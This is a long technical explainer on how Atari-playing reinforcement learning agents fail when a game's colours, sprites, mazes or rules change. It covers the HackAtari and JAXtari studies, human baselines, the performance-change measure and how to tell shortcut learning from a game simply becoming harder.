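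The measure does not reflect how good the agent was in the original game. IMPALA scored 9 in the original Pong, half as much as PPO, and 6 against the lazy enemy, a performance change of −0.10. An agent that had learned very little could have an equally small change, so the performance change has to be reported with the original score.

Random play often scores differently on the variation, so the formula subtracts a separate baseline for each version. In Asterix, the player collects useful objects and avoids harmful ones, and one variation turns the character into Obelix. PPO's score fell 35% on this variation, from 8,588 to 5,594, while the random-play score rose from 219 to 2,063. PPO's margin over random play therefore fell from 8,369 to 3,532, which gives a performance change of −0.58, a larger loss than the drop in raw score.

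Even this correction may be too small. Random play scored more than nine times as much with Obelix as in the original, and the people in the 2025 study scored 15 times as much, probably because each object is worth more points in that version. Subtracting a baseline corrects for points that any player would get, but not for a change in the points each success earns. PPO scored 39 times as much as random play on the original and less than three times as much on the variation, which suggests a larger loss than −0.58. For the same reason, a large gain on this variation is weak evidence of better play. IMPALA's score, for example, rose from 3,543 to 240,218, a performance change of about +71.

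The measure is also unreliable when the original margin is small, because the formula divides by it. In Boxing, the participants in the 2025 study averaged −2.75, while random play scored 1.50. When the player's character was red, the participants averaged −0.93 and random play scored 1.06. The formula gives a change of +0.53, which looks like a large improvement, although the participants did worse than random play both times.

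In most games, losses seldom go far beyond −1 because random play already scores close to the minimum, but gains have no such limit. A few large gains could therefore outweigh many collapses in an ordinary average. The JAXtari team uses the interquartile mean here too, and also reports the absolute size of each change. Using absolute sizes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that does much better on an easier game from one that does much worse.

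## Changes to how the game looks

A change is purely visual if the best way to play stays the same for anyone who can still recognise the objects. In the notation of the decision process, only the observation rule changes, from φ to a new rule φ′. Suppose some function h can turn each new picture back into the old one:

h(φ′(s)) = φ(s) for every state s

A player with a good policy for the original game could then convert each picture with h and play as before. The game is no harder, so any loss of score comes from the agent failing to recognise what is on the screen.

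Freeway with black cars meets this condition. Each lane's car has a fixed colour in the original, so an h could restore the colours. Freeway with invisible cars does not meet it, because no h could recover the hidden cars. Some variations that sound visual also change the rules. HackAtari's list of variations, *Modified Atari Games*, marks the switch from Asterix to Obelix as "more difficult". An example in the JAXtari paper replaces the coconuts in Kangaroo with fireballs, which are larger and so probably harder to dodge.

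### Robustness and adaptation

An agent has zero-shot visual robustness if it keeps its score when the game looks different, without any experience of the new look. Visual domain adaptation is less demanding because the agent may use experience of the new look, either to continue training or to learn to translate the new pictures into familiar ones. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues call all colour changes "visual domain adaptation", although they mostly test agents zero-shot.

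In their Freeway experiment, PPO agents trained on the original game averaged 31.4 crossings there and 24.6 when all the cars had the same colour. PPO agents trained from scratch on the single-colour version averaged 32.7, so the new picture contained everything an agent needed to play well. The original agents lost about a fifth of their score because they had not learned to play with the changed colours. The experiment does not show how much extra training they would have needed to catch up, because the agents that averaged 32.7 had not first trained on the original game.

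### Why a new colour can defeat a network

Because the usual preprocessing turns each frame grey, a new colour reaches most of these agents only as a change in brightness. A common formula for the conversion is:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

On a greyscale from 0 to 255, pure red becomes a fairly dark 76, pure green 150 and pure blue 29. Recolouring an object can therefore change how much it stands out from its background.

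The network detects objects by that contrast. In the PPO network that Delfosse and colleagues used for JAXtari, the first layer has 32 filters. Each filter slides across the picture, computes a weighted sum of the brightness values in each patch of 8 by 8 pixels it covers, and replaces negative sums with zero.

As a simplified example, take a filter that has learned to find a bright ball on a darker background. It subtracts the brightness of the surroundings from that of the ball, then subtracts a threshold of 50:

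- **Original ball, brightness 200, on a background of 100:** 200 − 100 − 50 = 50, so the filter responds.
- **Ball recoloured to 140:** 140 − 100 − 50 = −10, so the output is zero.
- **Ball recoloured to 76:** 76 − 100 − 50 = −74, so the output is again zero.

The ball is still visible in both recoloured versions, and a filter with different weights could find it. But the ball had the same brightness in every training picture, so training did not reward the network for developing such a filter. The later layers, which choose the action, depend on the first layer's output.

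A recoloured object can also trigger the wrong filters. In the original Boxing, the agent's boxer is white and the opponent's is black. A dark red boxer might look more like the opponent than like the agent's own boxer.

This explanation fits the results below, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments measured scores, not the responses of individual filters.

### When the test would be unfair

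Two different colours can have the same grey value. With the formula above, pure red and a green of strength 130 both become 76. A person would easily see a red object on that green background, but no policy could detect it from the agent's grey input, so a low score would not be evidence of what the agent had learned.

A fair visual change must therefore preserve the information in the picture the agent receives after all the preprocessing. Turning the frame grey is only one step that can lose information. Shrinking the screen to 84 by 84 pixels blends small objects into their surroundings, which further weakens low contrast. The JAXtari preprocessing also combines the last two frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel. This suits bright objects on a dark background, but a dark object moving across a light background loses every pixel where the background showed in either frame,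 and it disappears if it moves by more than its own width between the frames.

Human scores do not settle whether a change is fair to the agent, because people play in full colour while the agent sees small grey frames. In the 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues, participants averaged 8.4 points in the original Breakout and 10.3 with a red paddle and ball, so the change clearly did not harm their play.

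Training a new agent on the variation with the same preprocessing is more informative. The Freeway agents trained this way reached 32.7, so the single-colour cars were visible enough. The evidence for Breakout is weaker. IMPALA, one of the six algorithms, still scored 76 points with the red paddle and ball, compared with 1 for random play. If it received the same kind of grey frames as the others, the paddle and ball must have been visible. No agent did comparably well in Boxing or River Raid, so invisible objects could still explain the poor scores in those two games.

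### The 2025 results

Blüml and colleagues tested trained agents on five colour changes without retraining them. Each cell in the table gives the score on the original game, then the score on the variation.

| Variation | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN | Random play on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 1 |
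| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 | 1 |
| Breakout, all blocks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 | 1 |
| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | no agent | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 | 1,476 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 32 → 18 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 | 0 |

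In Boxing, all six algorithms went from winning easily to playing slightly worse than random. In Breakout with the red paddle and ball, IMPALA kept about a quarter of its score, far more than any other agent. It did no better than the others in Boxing, so its advantage in Breakout did not come from a general resistance to new colours.

The most surprising results came from River Raid, in which the player flies a jet up a river, shooting targets and avoiding the banks. Every agent scored less than half as much as random play, though an agent that could not see the screen should have done about as well as random play. The unfamiliar picture may have pushed the networks towards the same few commands, crashing the jet early, while random play varied its steering and fired some useful shots.

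The losses in Freeway were much smaller, but the agents may still have seen the black cars poorly. A collision only sends the chicken back, so an agent that walks steadily upwards will complete some crossings without responding to the cars. Tests with HackAtari's invisible cars could measure how many, giving a baseline for judging a score of 25.

The drop in PPO's Freeway score is also almost the same as in 2024, when the score fell from 31.4 to 24.6, even though the 2025 agents had trained for at least five times as long. In this game, at least, longer training on the original version did not make PPO less sensitive to the colour of the cars.

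### Which objects the policy depends on

The two Breakout variations give the clearest contrast. PPO lost 99% of its score when the paddle and ball changed colour, but its score rose slightly when all the blocks changed colour. Its policy evidently depends on how the paddle and ball look, and hardly at all on the colour of the blocks. This makes sense, since an agent can return the ball without tracking the blocks.

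The conclusion does not hold for every algorithm. i-DQN lost more than half its score when the blocks turned red, and its confidence intervals, 219 to 295 on the original game and 63 to 173 on the variation, do not overlap. It had learned to use the blocks' appearance in a way that PPO had not. IMPALA's drop from 303 to 247 is less certain because its intervals overlap.

Even for PPO, there are several things the contrast cannot show:

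- **Whether the changes were equally large.** "Red" describes the new colour and not the size of the change in brightness. If the blocks ended up close to their old grey values, the agent had little to cope with.
- **Whether the paddle or the ball was responsible.** HackAtari recolours them together. An agent that loses sight of either one will miss, so the score would be about the same. JAXtari has separate modifications for the paddle, the ball and the blocks, which makes it possible to test each alone.
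- **Whether the agent had learned the wrong strategy.** The paddle and ball are exactly what a good player should watch. An agent that fails when they change colour may be following the right objects but recognising them by a superficial feature.

The collapse therefore looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralisation. When the ball in Breakout is red, the agent mostly misses it rather than competently pursuing some other goal.

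The River Raid result doesn't show even which objects mattered. The paper's appendix describes the variation as a new colour for the player, but HackAtari's own list describes it as recolouring every element of the game. If the list is right, the test changed the jet, the targets and the river at once. HackAtari also has one variation that recolours only the objects and another that turns only the river red, so a follow-up could test the objects and the river separately.

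### New shapes

A sprite is the small picture that a game draws for an object. Replacing a sprite changes the object's shape as well as its brightness, so it tests more than recolouring does. In the maze game Amidar, Blüml and colleagues replaced the player's character with a paint roller in one version and the enemies with pigs in another.

PPO's score fell from 1,052 to 271 with the paint roller but rose to 1,313 with the pigs. This resembles Breakout, where PPO also depended on the look of the object it controlled. i-DQN showed the opposite pattern, with its score falling only from 666 to 529 with the paint roller but to 70 with the pigs. Two agents can therefore play the same game at a broadly similar level while relying on the appearance of different objects, and their original scores would not show this difference.

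The Amidar results are a little harder to interpret than those for the colour changes. Human participants averaged 115 points on the original game and 360 when playing as the paint roller, so the new character did not hurt their scores. But they always played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

The later JAXtari experiments extended these tests to more kinds of visual change. Delfosse and colleagues found that swapping sprites without changing the gameplay was enough to make pixel-based PPO agents fail on several games. The Freeway options include a frog in place of the chicken, bicycles in place of the cars, new lane colours and a green score. An experimenter can apply these separately or together. The green score is a useful control because playing well doesn't require reading the score.

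Some options in JAXtari's visual collections are unfair tests because they remove information that the original picture contained. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, one modification draws every type of enemy as the same white saucer, and another hides the upper two-thirds of the screen behind fog.

JAXtari also includes plain rectangles that can replace the original sprites, for users without a licence for the Atari games. The rules are the same with either set, but the agents' sensitivity to appearance suggests that a policy trained on rectangles could fail on the original sprites. Researchers comparing JAXtari scores therefore need to know which set each agent saw.

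### New backgrounds

Tests of new backgrounds go back to at least 2018, when Zhang, Wu and Pineau put natural video behind Atari games in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*. Video is a harsher test than a change of colour because it fills the agent's four stacked frames with movement unrelated to the game.

The 2025 study made gentler changes to the scenery. In the shooting game Star Gunner, one variation removes the mountains and another keeps them still while the player moves. i-DQN's score fell from 55,411 to 9,726 without the mountains but was 53,965 when they stood still, so it seems to have relied on the mountains being visible but not on their movement. Removing the mountains barely affected IMPALA, whose score went from 166,881 to 171,169. PPO's average fell by almost half, from 29,288 to 15,781, but its scores varied so much that the confidence intervals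 overlap.

### Translating the picture

An agent that fails when a game looks different may not need a new policy. Also in 2018, Gamrian and Goldberg used image-to-image translation to help a trained agent play visually altered versions of Breakout. A second network learns to redraw each altered frame in the style of the original game, and the agent plays from the redrawn frames. In the notation above, the second network learns an approximation of h.

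The method separates perception from decision-making. If the agent recovers its score with translated pictures, its policy was sound and it had only failed to recognise the new picture. But the translator has to train on pictures from the altered game, so this is adaptation rather than zero-shot robustness. The translator also has to get small details right. A translated frame of Breakout without the ball would be useless to the agent, yet it would score almost perfectly on any measure that averages over pixels, because the ball covers a tiny part of the screen.

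### Training on varied pictures

Data augmentation is meant to prevent the failure by showing the agent randomly altered copies of its pictures during training. The correct action stays the same, so the agent cannot succeed by relying on the features that vary. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues name two well-known methods of this kind for reinforcement learning, RAD (2020) and DrQ (2021).

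Augmentation can be expected to help only with the kinds of change it includes. DrQ, for example, mainly shifts the picture by a few pixels, which discourages a network from relying on exact positions but doesn't change objects' brightness. Making the whole frame lighter or darker does change their brightness, but an object that was brighter than its background stays brighter. Recolouring only the ball can make it darker than its background.

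Recolouring individual objects at random during training, a form of domain randomisation, is a closer match. HackAtari can already change the colours of the paddle and ball at the start of each game of Breakout, and of the enemies in Seaquest each time they cross the screen. Delfosse and colleagues propose doing this on a larger scale in JAXtari, where thousands of differently coloured copies of a game could run at once. They do not report an experiment, so it is still unclear how much of the loss in Boxing or Breakout such training would prevent.

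Blüml and colleagues call randomisation a partial defence that does not stop agents from failing when a cue they relied on disappears. They also warn that agents could overfit HackAtari's own variations as more researchers use them. A test after randomised training should therefore use colours and sprites that the agent has not seen, or it will measure only how well the agent learned the training set.

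Randomising colours can also remove useful information. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts change colour when the player can safely eat them. Some evidence suggests that agents can do well without such details. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on frames that showed every object as a plain white box on an empty background. These agents averaged 4,833 points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 3,174 for agents that saw the usual grey frames. However, the white-box frames also left out the maze, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing colour. Recolouring does not affect agents that receive only the positions of objects, as long as the method for finding those objects still works.

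## Changes to how the game behaves

A dynamics change makes objects move or respond differently but leaves them looking as they did in training. In the notation of the decision process, the transition rule T becomes T′ while the observation rule φ stays the same. Redrawing the picture cannot undo such a change. The best way to play may also be different, so a low score is harder to interpret than it is after a change of colour.

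How to interpret an agent's failure after a rule change depends on whether a single policy could play both versions well. If some policy achieves an average score close to the maximum in both, an agent could have learned it from the original game. An agent that scores far worse after the change has learned a different policy, typically one that relied on two things occurring together in the original game that the change separated. If no policy plays both versions well, the changed game requires a new skill, which an agent tested without further training has had no chance to learn.

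Some changes fall in between, such as making the ball in Breakout drift slowly sideways. An agent that keeps its paddle under the ball at every step can still return it, but one that works out the landing point early and waits there will miss, even though both may play the original game equally well.

### Lazy Enemy Pong

In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height predicts the ball's height. Call the ball's height b and the opponent's paddle height o, and suppose that the agent steers its own paddle towards a mixture of the two:

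target = w × b + (1 − w) × o

A real network computes something more complicated, but the problem is the same. During training o stays close to b, so the target is close to b for any w. An agent with w = 0.1, which mostly follows the opponent, wins about as often as one with w = 0.9, so the reward has little effect on w.

An importance map is little help in finding w. Moving either object changes the agent's choice for any w between 0 and 1, so the map marks both.

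Lazy Enemy separates the ball's height b from the opponent's paddle height o by holding the opponent's paddle still while the ball moves towards the agent. Suppose the opponent's paddle stops at height 90 and the ball arrives at 140. The agent with w = 0.9 aims for 135 and probably hits the ball. The agent with w = 0.1 aims for 95 and misses by 45 pixels.

The table gives the zero-shot scores that Blüml and colleagues reported in 2025 for Lazy Enemy and several other changes in behaviour. Each cell shows the score on the original game, then the score on the variation.

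| Variation | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN | Random play on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | −21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze 1 | 4,232 → 602 | no agent | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,667 → 328 | 3,961 → 1,412 | 202 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze 2 | 4,232 → 333 | no agent | 7,225 → 326 | 3,652 → 786 | 3,667 → 408 | 3,961 → 432 | 232 |
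| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze 3 | 4,232 → 356 | no agent | 7,225 → 347 | 3,652 → 738 | 3,667 → 176 | 3,961 → 231 | 188 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | no agent | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | 3,225 → 3,853 | 6,183 → 2,863 | 118 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | no agent | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 | 126 |
| Boxing, boxers' positions swapped | 92 → 47 | 77 → −16 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | 96 → 67 | 95 → 46 | 1 |
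| Fishing Derby, fish kept to the two sides | 32 → −90 | 5 → −84 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 | 32 → 20 | 42 → −94 | not given |

A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so a score of −15 means losing by about 21 to 6. Five of the six algorithms won the original game but lost heavily on the variation. The sixth, IMPALA, had confidence intervals of 7 to 11 on the original and 1 to 10 on the variation. These overlap, so its performance may not have dropped. IMPALA was one of the two weakest players of the original game, so a ranking by original score would have placed it below agents that lose heavily to the lazy opponent.

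The lazy opponent is no stronger than the original one. It stays where it last hit the ball until the agent returns it, whereas the original opponent follows the ball the whole time. People in the 2025 study did slightly better against the lazy opponent, averaging −12.2 compared with −15.2 on the original.

The collapse shows that these agents need the opponent's paddle to move in its usual way, but it doesn't prove that they steer by it. A network that mostly follows the ball might still fail because the ball and the paddle were never so far apart in training. Delfosse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball, but a missing paddle is unfamiliar too. Recording where the agent moves would be more decisive, because an agent that steers by the opponent should bring its paddle to the frozen height wherever the ball goes.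 That agent would be competently pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that moved indecisively would have lost the ability to play.

### Training afresh on the variation

A low zero-shot score could also mean that the variation is hard or no longer offers many points. The 2024 HackAtari experiments checked this by training new PPO agents on each variation.

| Variation | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variation | Trained and tested on the variation | People, original → variation | Random play on the variation |
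|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 | 135 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Freeway, aligned cars | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 | 0 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 | 109 |

In Pong, the new agents scored 18.1 against the lazy enemy. PPO can therefore train an agent to play very well without the clue from the opponent's paddle, using the same kind of pictures.

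The control is also a better baseline than the original score. In Space Invaders without shields, the original agents lost about a third of their points, while agents trained without shields scored 1,181. After subtracting the random-play score from both, the original agents scored only 36% as much as the agents trained without shields. The same calculation gives 70% for the aligned cars in Freeway, 20% for Lazy Enemy, 15% for the new maze and 14% for one-armed Boxing.

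One-armed Boxing has the lowest share, but it is weak evidence that the agents learned a shortcut. Punches with the disabled arm no longer land. People's scores fell by 13 points, and the score from random play, about 1 on the original, fell by a similar amount, so the game is evidently harder for anyone who has not practised it. The PPO agents, which scored 1.9, still did better than the human players. Agents trained from scratch with one arm scored 82.2, so one arm is enough to win comfortably. The original agents therefore failed to adapt, but nothing in their training had prepared them for a missing arm.

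Training new agents from scratch on a variation shows that some policy can play it well, but not that the same policy would also play the original game well. Testing the new agents on the original game would help check this. If an agent trained with one arm also won ordinary Boxing, a single policy could play both games, and the original agents' failure on the variation would look more like narrow learning.

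When Blüml and colleagues swapped the positions of the two boxers in Boxing, IMPALA scored 94 on both the original and the changed version without retraining, while PPO fell from 99 to 57. Training on the original alone can therefore produce a policy that plays both versions almost perfectly, so PPO's drop must come from what PPO learned.

Fishing Derby is a more extreme case. The player and an opponent compete to catch fish, and the first to reach 99 points wins. The variation keeps half the fish on one side of the lake and half on the other. PPO scored −98, close to the worst possible result. IMPALA and i-DQN still won, with 27 and 20 points, so agents can win this variation without having trained on it.

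### New mazes in Ms. Pac-Man

PPO scored highest of the 2025 agents on the original Ms. Pac-Man, but it kept only about 2% of its margin over random play in each of the three new mazes. New mazes are unlikely to be simply harder, because in the 2024 control, agents trained in a different maze scored 2,228 in that maze, close to the 2,312 that the original agents scored in the original maze.

The 2025 PPO agents trained for longer than the 2024 agents and scored three times as much on the original game, but they did no better in a new maze. Delfosse and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that the agents follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate. The agents had little reason to learn, because if the walls never move during training, "turn left at this spot" and "turn left where the corridor opens" earn the same reward, much as following the ball and following the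 opponent do in Pong.

The results also varied between mazes. MDQN kept about a third of its margin in the first new maze but very little in the other two, so testing only the first would have made MDQN look much better.

Human players also did worse in the first new maze. In the 2025 study, their average score fell from 997 to 674, a loss of 37% of their margin over random play, compared with 98% for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they too had learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze. In the small 2024 study, the players' average rose instead, but scores varied so much between players that this is weak evidence.

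### Shifted shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens from behind three shields, which block shots from both the player and the aliens. The 2025 study moved the shields one or three pixels to the right. In the shrunken image the agent receives, these shifts are about half a pixel and one and a half pixels. Blüml and colleagues say that people often don't notice the shifts, and human scores rose from 238 to 287 with the larger one.

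DQN lost more than two-thirds of its score after a shift of one pixel and almost nine-tenths after three. The one-pixel loss is only just distinguishable from chance, because the confidence intervals nearly overlap (2,305 to 7,020 on the original and 949 to 2,302 on the variation). i-DQN and MDQN also lost most of their scores after a three-pixel shift. PPO and IMPALA lost less, and their intervals on the original and shifted games overlap. PPO's small gain after a one-pixel shift is also within its interval.

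Moving the shields is not clearly a visual change or a dynamics change. It fails the test for a purely visual change because the shields now block different shots, so redrawing them in their old places would mislead the player. But the rule that a shield stops a shot has not changed. If the shields' position counts as part of the state, the experiment changes the starting distribution p but not T.

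The loss may have occurred because DQN learned to fire from exact spots beside the shields, and its shots from those spots now hit them. The shifted edges may instead have disrupted the filters in its first layer, as a new colour can. Researchers could test these explanations separately by modifying the game to draw the shields in their new places while they still block shots in the old ones, and then doing the reverse. The change in appearance seems the more likely cause, since such a small shift has so little effect on human play.

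### Earlier tests on the games' own modes

Before HackAtari, researchers tested agents on the modes and difficulty levels that came with the games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling published the first such results in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They preferred the built-in modes because the original designers made them to entertain people, not to prove a point about learning algorithms. They noted that Witty and colleagues, by contrast, had proposed varying a single game, Amidar. The Toybox test that launched the Breakout ball at new angles changed only the starting state, so a policy that tracks the ball should still work.

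Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games and tested it on nine other modes, averaging over five training runs. For comparison, they trained new agents on each mode. They also repeated the experiment with regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They used two kinds:

- **Dropout** switches off randomly chosen units during training, here 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the next layer, so that the network can't depend on any few of them.
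- **ℓ2 regularisation** adds a penalty to the training loss, (λ/2) × the sum of the squared weights, with λ = 0.0001. The penalty favours small weights.

The last column of the table shows regularised agents that trained for 50 million frames on the default version and then for 50 million more on the new mode.

| Mode | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, regularised | From scratch, 50M frames | From scratch, 100M frames | Regularised, then 50M on the mode |
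|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and denser traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| The same, with collisions sending the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 5,027 | 4,105 |
| Hero, starting at a later level | 34 | 30 | 326 | 324 | 211 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 55 | 96 |
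| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 980 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 | 907 | 920 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 | 568 | 583 |

Without regularisation, the original agents did worse than agents trained from scratch on eight of the nine modes. The mode with moving shields gave an early example of the 2025 result. DQN learned this mode as well as it learned the default game, where it scored 699, but an agent trained only with fixed shields scored 259 when the shields moved.

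The team also tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training. On the two modes with denser traffic, scores rose and then fell, while the score on the default game kept improving. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a learner gets better at its training task but worse at similar ones.

Regularisation raised the zero-shot score on seven modes, but the gains in Freeway are less impressive than they look. On the two denser modes, the regularised agents did about as well as repeating the best single command, which scored 5.0 and 4.2. The unregularised agents scored lower. The team had also used Freeway to choose the regularisation strength, partly based on agents' evaluation performance, so Freeway was not an independent test.

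The benefit was clearer when the agents could keep learning. After 50 million frames on the new mode, regularised agents beat agents trained from scratch for just as long on eight of the nine modes. On six, they also beat agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, which matched their total training. In Freeway, a network that has already learned to go up reaches the far side often enough to learn from it, while a new network rarely gets there by chance.

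These modes often change several things at once. In Space Invaders, for example, one combines moving shields with a wider ship. To tell whether the two changes interact, an experimenter needs four scores:

interaction = S(both) − S(shields only) − S(ship only) + S(neither)

A value of zero means that the losses add together. Farebrother and colleagues did not test the wider ship alone, so their results don't show whether this is the case. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) studied such combinations systematically and found that zero-shot transfer from the basic games was possible, but that interactions between the changes explained much of the variation in performance. An agent that copes with two changes separately may still fail when both occur.

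Training on several modes is another way to help an agent generalise. In *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained IMPALA on several modes of a game, then tested it on modes it had never seen. For the same total amount of training data, agents trained on more modes generalised better. This advantage could persist after 200 million frames of further training on the new mode. Larger networks became critical as the number of training modes grew, so agents may learn narrow policies partly because Atari research commonly uses small networks.

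### The 2025 and 2026 experiments compared with earlier ones

Blüml and colleagues object that many earlier tests used harder versions of the games, where a drop in score may only show that an agent adapts poorly. They chose changes that should not lower people's scores, and checked this with human players. But they trained their agents only on the original games, so the 2025 results have no comparison with agents trained from scratch on each variation. The 2024 experiments include that comparison for Lazy Enemy and the new mazes, but only for PPO and with much shorter training.

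In the 2026 JAXtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues found that simpler gameplay alone made PPO agents fail in several games. Their overall average combines visual changes with changes to the game's behaviour, so it does not show how sensitive the agents are to the second kind alone.

The 2025 study varied the size of a change on a small scale by moving the shields one pixel and then three. JAXtari also makes this kind of test easier. For example, its modifications for the shooting game Atlantis include three speeds, and testing an agent at each would show whether its score declines gradually or collapses at some point. Because PPO can train on a JAXtari game in about half an hour, researchers could train a new agent at every setting for comparison.

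## Whether failing an easier game shows the wrong lesson was learned

A low score on a changed game may only mean that the game became harder. To rule this out, Blüml and colleagues built their 2025 study around simplifications, which are variations on which people who know the original score at least as well as before. Their argument has four steps:

1. The variation is no harder than the original game.
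2. An agent that had learned the intended task would therefore keep its score.
3. The agents' scores collapse.
4. The agents must therefore have learned something else, which the paper calls a shortcut.

The fourth step follows if the first three are true, but they are not equally secure in every game.

Blüml and colleagues judge whether a changed game is "no harder" by how well people play it. This standard falls between two others. Requiring only that the best possible score be at least as high is too weak, because a version of Pong with the joystick directions reversed would qualify, and an agent that had learned the original properly would still lose. A stricter standard would require every policy to score at least as high, but then no agent's score could ever fall.

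### How people did on the easier versions

In the online human study, participants practised the original game, then played it for a score, and then played the variation. Blüml and colleagues give 134 participants in the main text, but report in an appendix that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games and fell on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

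The Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man variations are not simplifications by the paper's own standard. Agents did very badly on both, but those failures don't show that they learned the wrong lesson, because the games may have become harder.

The smaller human study from 2024 had a similar result. Delfosse and colleagues let people practise until they felt comfortable, scored them for five minutes on the original game, and then switched them to a variation they had never seen. Average scores rose on eight of the nine variations and fell only on one-armed Boxing.

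Some of the improvement could come from practice, since people in both studies played the variation last. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much. But the argument depends only on the variations being no harder than the originals, so practice would undermine it only where it hid a real increase in difficulty.

The participants may also have known more about the changes than the agents did. The consent form in the 2025 paper mentions "unknown changes", but a sample briefing page includes the line "All cars are stopped." Someone who reads this before playing Freeway doesn't have to discover the change. The agents received no such message, so the two tests were not quite the same.

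A more serious problem is that the participants were mostly beginners. They averaged 8.4 points in the original Breakout, where PPO scored 391, and 997 in Ms. Pac-Man, where PPO scored 7,225. In Boxing, they did worse than random play. Beginners have few specialised habits for a change to disrupt. If every key on a keyboard were moved slightly to the left, a fast touch typist would probably lose more speed than someone who types with two fingers and looks at the keys, although the typist has not misunderstood how to type. Testing human experts at the original games would show how much of the agents' loss would occur with any highly practised skill.

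### Whether human ease is the right standard

People also bring outside knowledge to a game. They know that stopped cars in Freeway cannot run the chicken over and that a ladder in Kangaroo is for climbing. A PPO agent starts with random weights and learns everything from the pictures and the score. In training, it has only seen the cars move. Four stacked frames of stationary traffic may therefore be less familiar to it than slightly faster traffic, even though a person would find the stationary traffic easier.

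Blüml and colleagues discuss such inductive biases, the assumptions a learner brings to a new situation, as part of the difference between people and agents. Their title compares agents with human intelligence, so a lack of human background knowledge is part of what they set out to measure. This is a good answer if the claim is that the agents do not generalise as people do. It helps less with the fourth step of the argument, which is about what the agents learned from the original game. An agent could learn everything there is to learn from the original game and still lack the knowledge that makes the variation easy for a person.

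Comparing agents with each other gives a standard that does not depend on human knowledge. IMPALA, trained only on the original games, also played well in Freeway with stopped cars, in Boxing with the boxers' positions swapped and in Fishing Derby with the fish kept to the two sides. A lack of human knowledge therefore cannot fully explain why other agents failed those variations. This comparison cannot help where every agent failed, as in Boxing with a red boxer.

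Researchers could also give agents some of the missing knowledge. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues suggest connecting the games to models trained on text and images, to test whether general common sense lets an agent handle a changed game on the first attempt. If it did, ordinary agents' failures would seem to come more from missing background knowledge than from learning the wrong lesson.

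An agent can fail to learn the right rule without learning a wrong one. Training does not favour either of two policies that differ only in situations the agent never meets. If the variation creates such a situation and the agent fails, this shows that the original game did not determine the right behaviour there, but not that the agent had a definite rule, such as "follow the opponent's paddle", and applied it in the wrong place.

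### When the easier version removes the points

The second step holds only if what earned points in the original game still earns them in the variation. That is not true in two of the most striking results. PPO scored 13,525 in the original Kangaroo and 0 with the monkeys and coconuts removed. It scored 1,836 in the original Seaquest and 0 with the enemies removed.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders to rescue her baby. She can also punch monkeys, and agents learn to do this because it earns more points than the rescue. When the monkeys are removed, these agents have nothing to punch. Delfosse and colleagues observed in 2024 that agents playing Seaquest usually shoot enemies until the submarine runs out of oxygen. Such agents never surface with the divers they have collected, which is the only way to score when the enemies are removed.

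The human players knew what to do from the game's description. The agents had only the score, and in both games they had learned from it to attack. That was a good way to do the task if the task was to maximise the score. If the task was to rescue the joey, the agents had not learned it, at least partly because of how the designers awarded points. A shortcut in the usual sense involves mistaking one cue for another, and the agents did not have to do that in either case.

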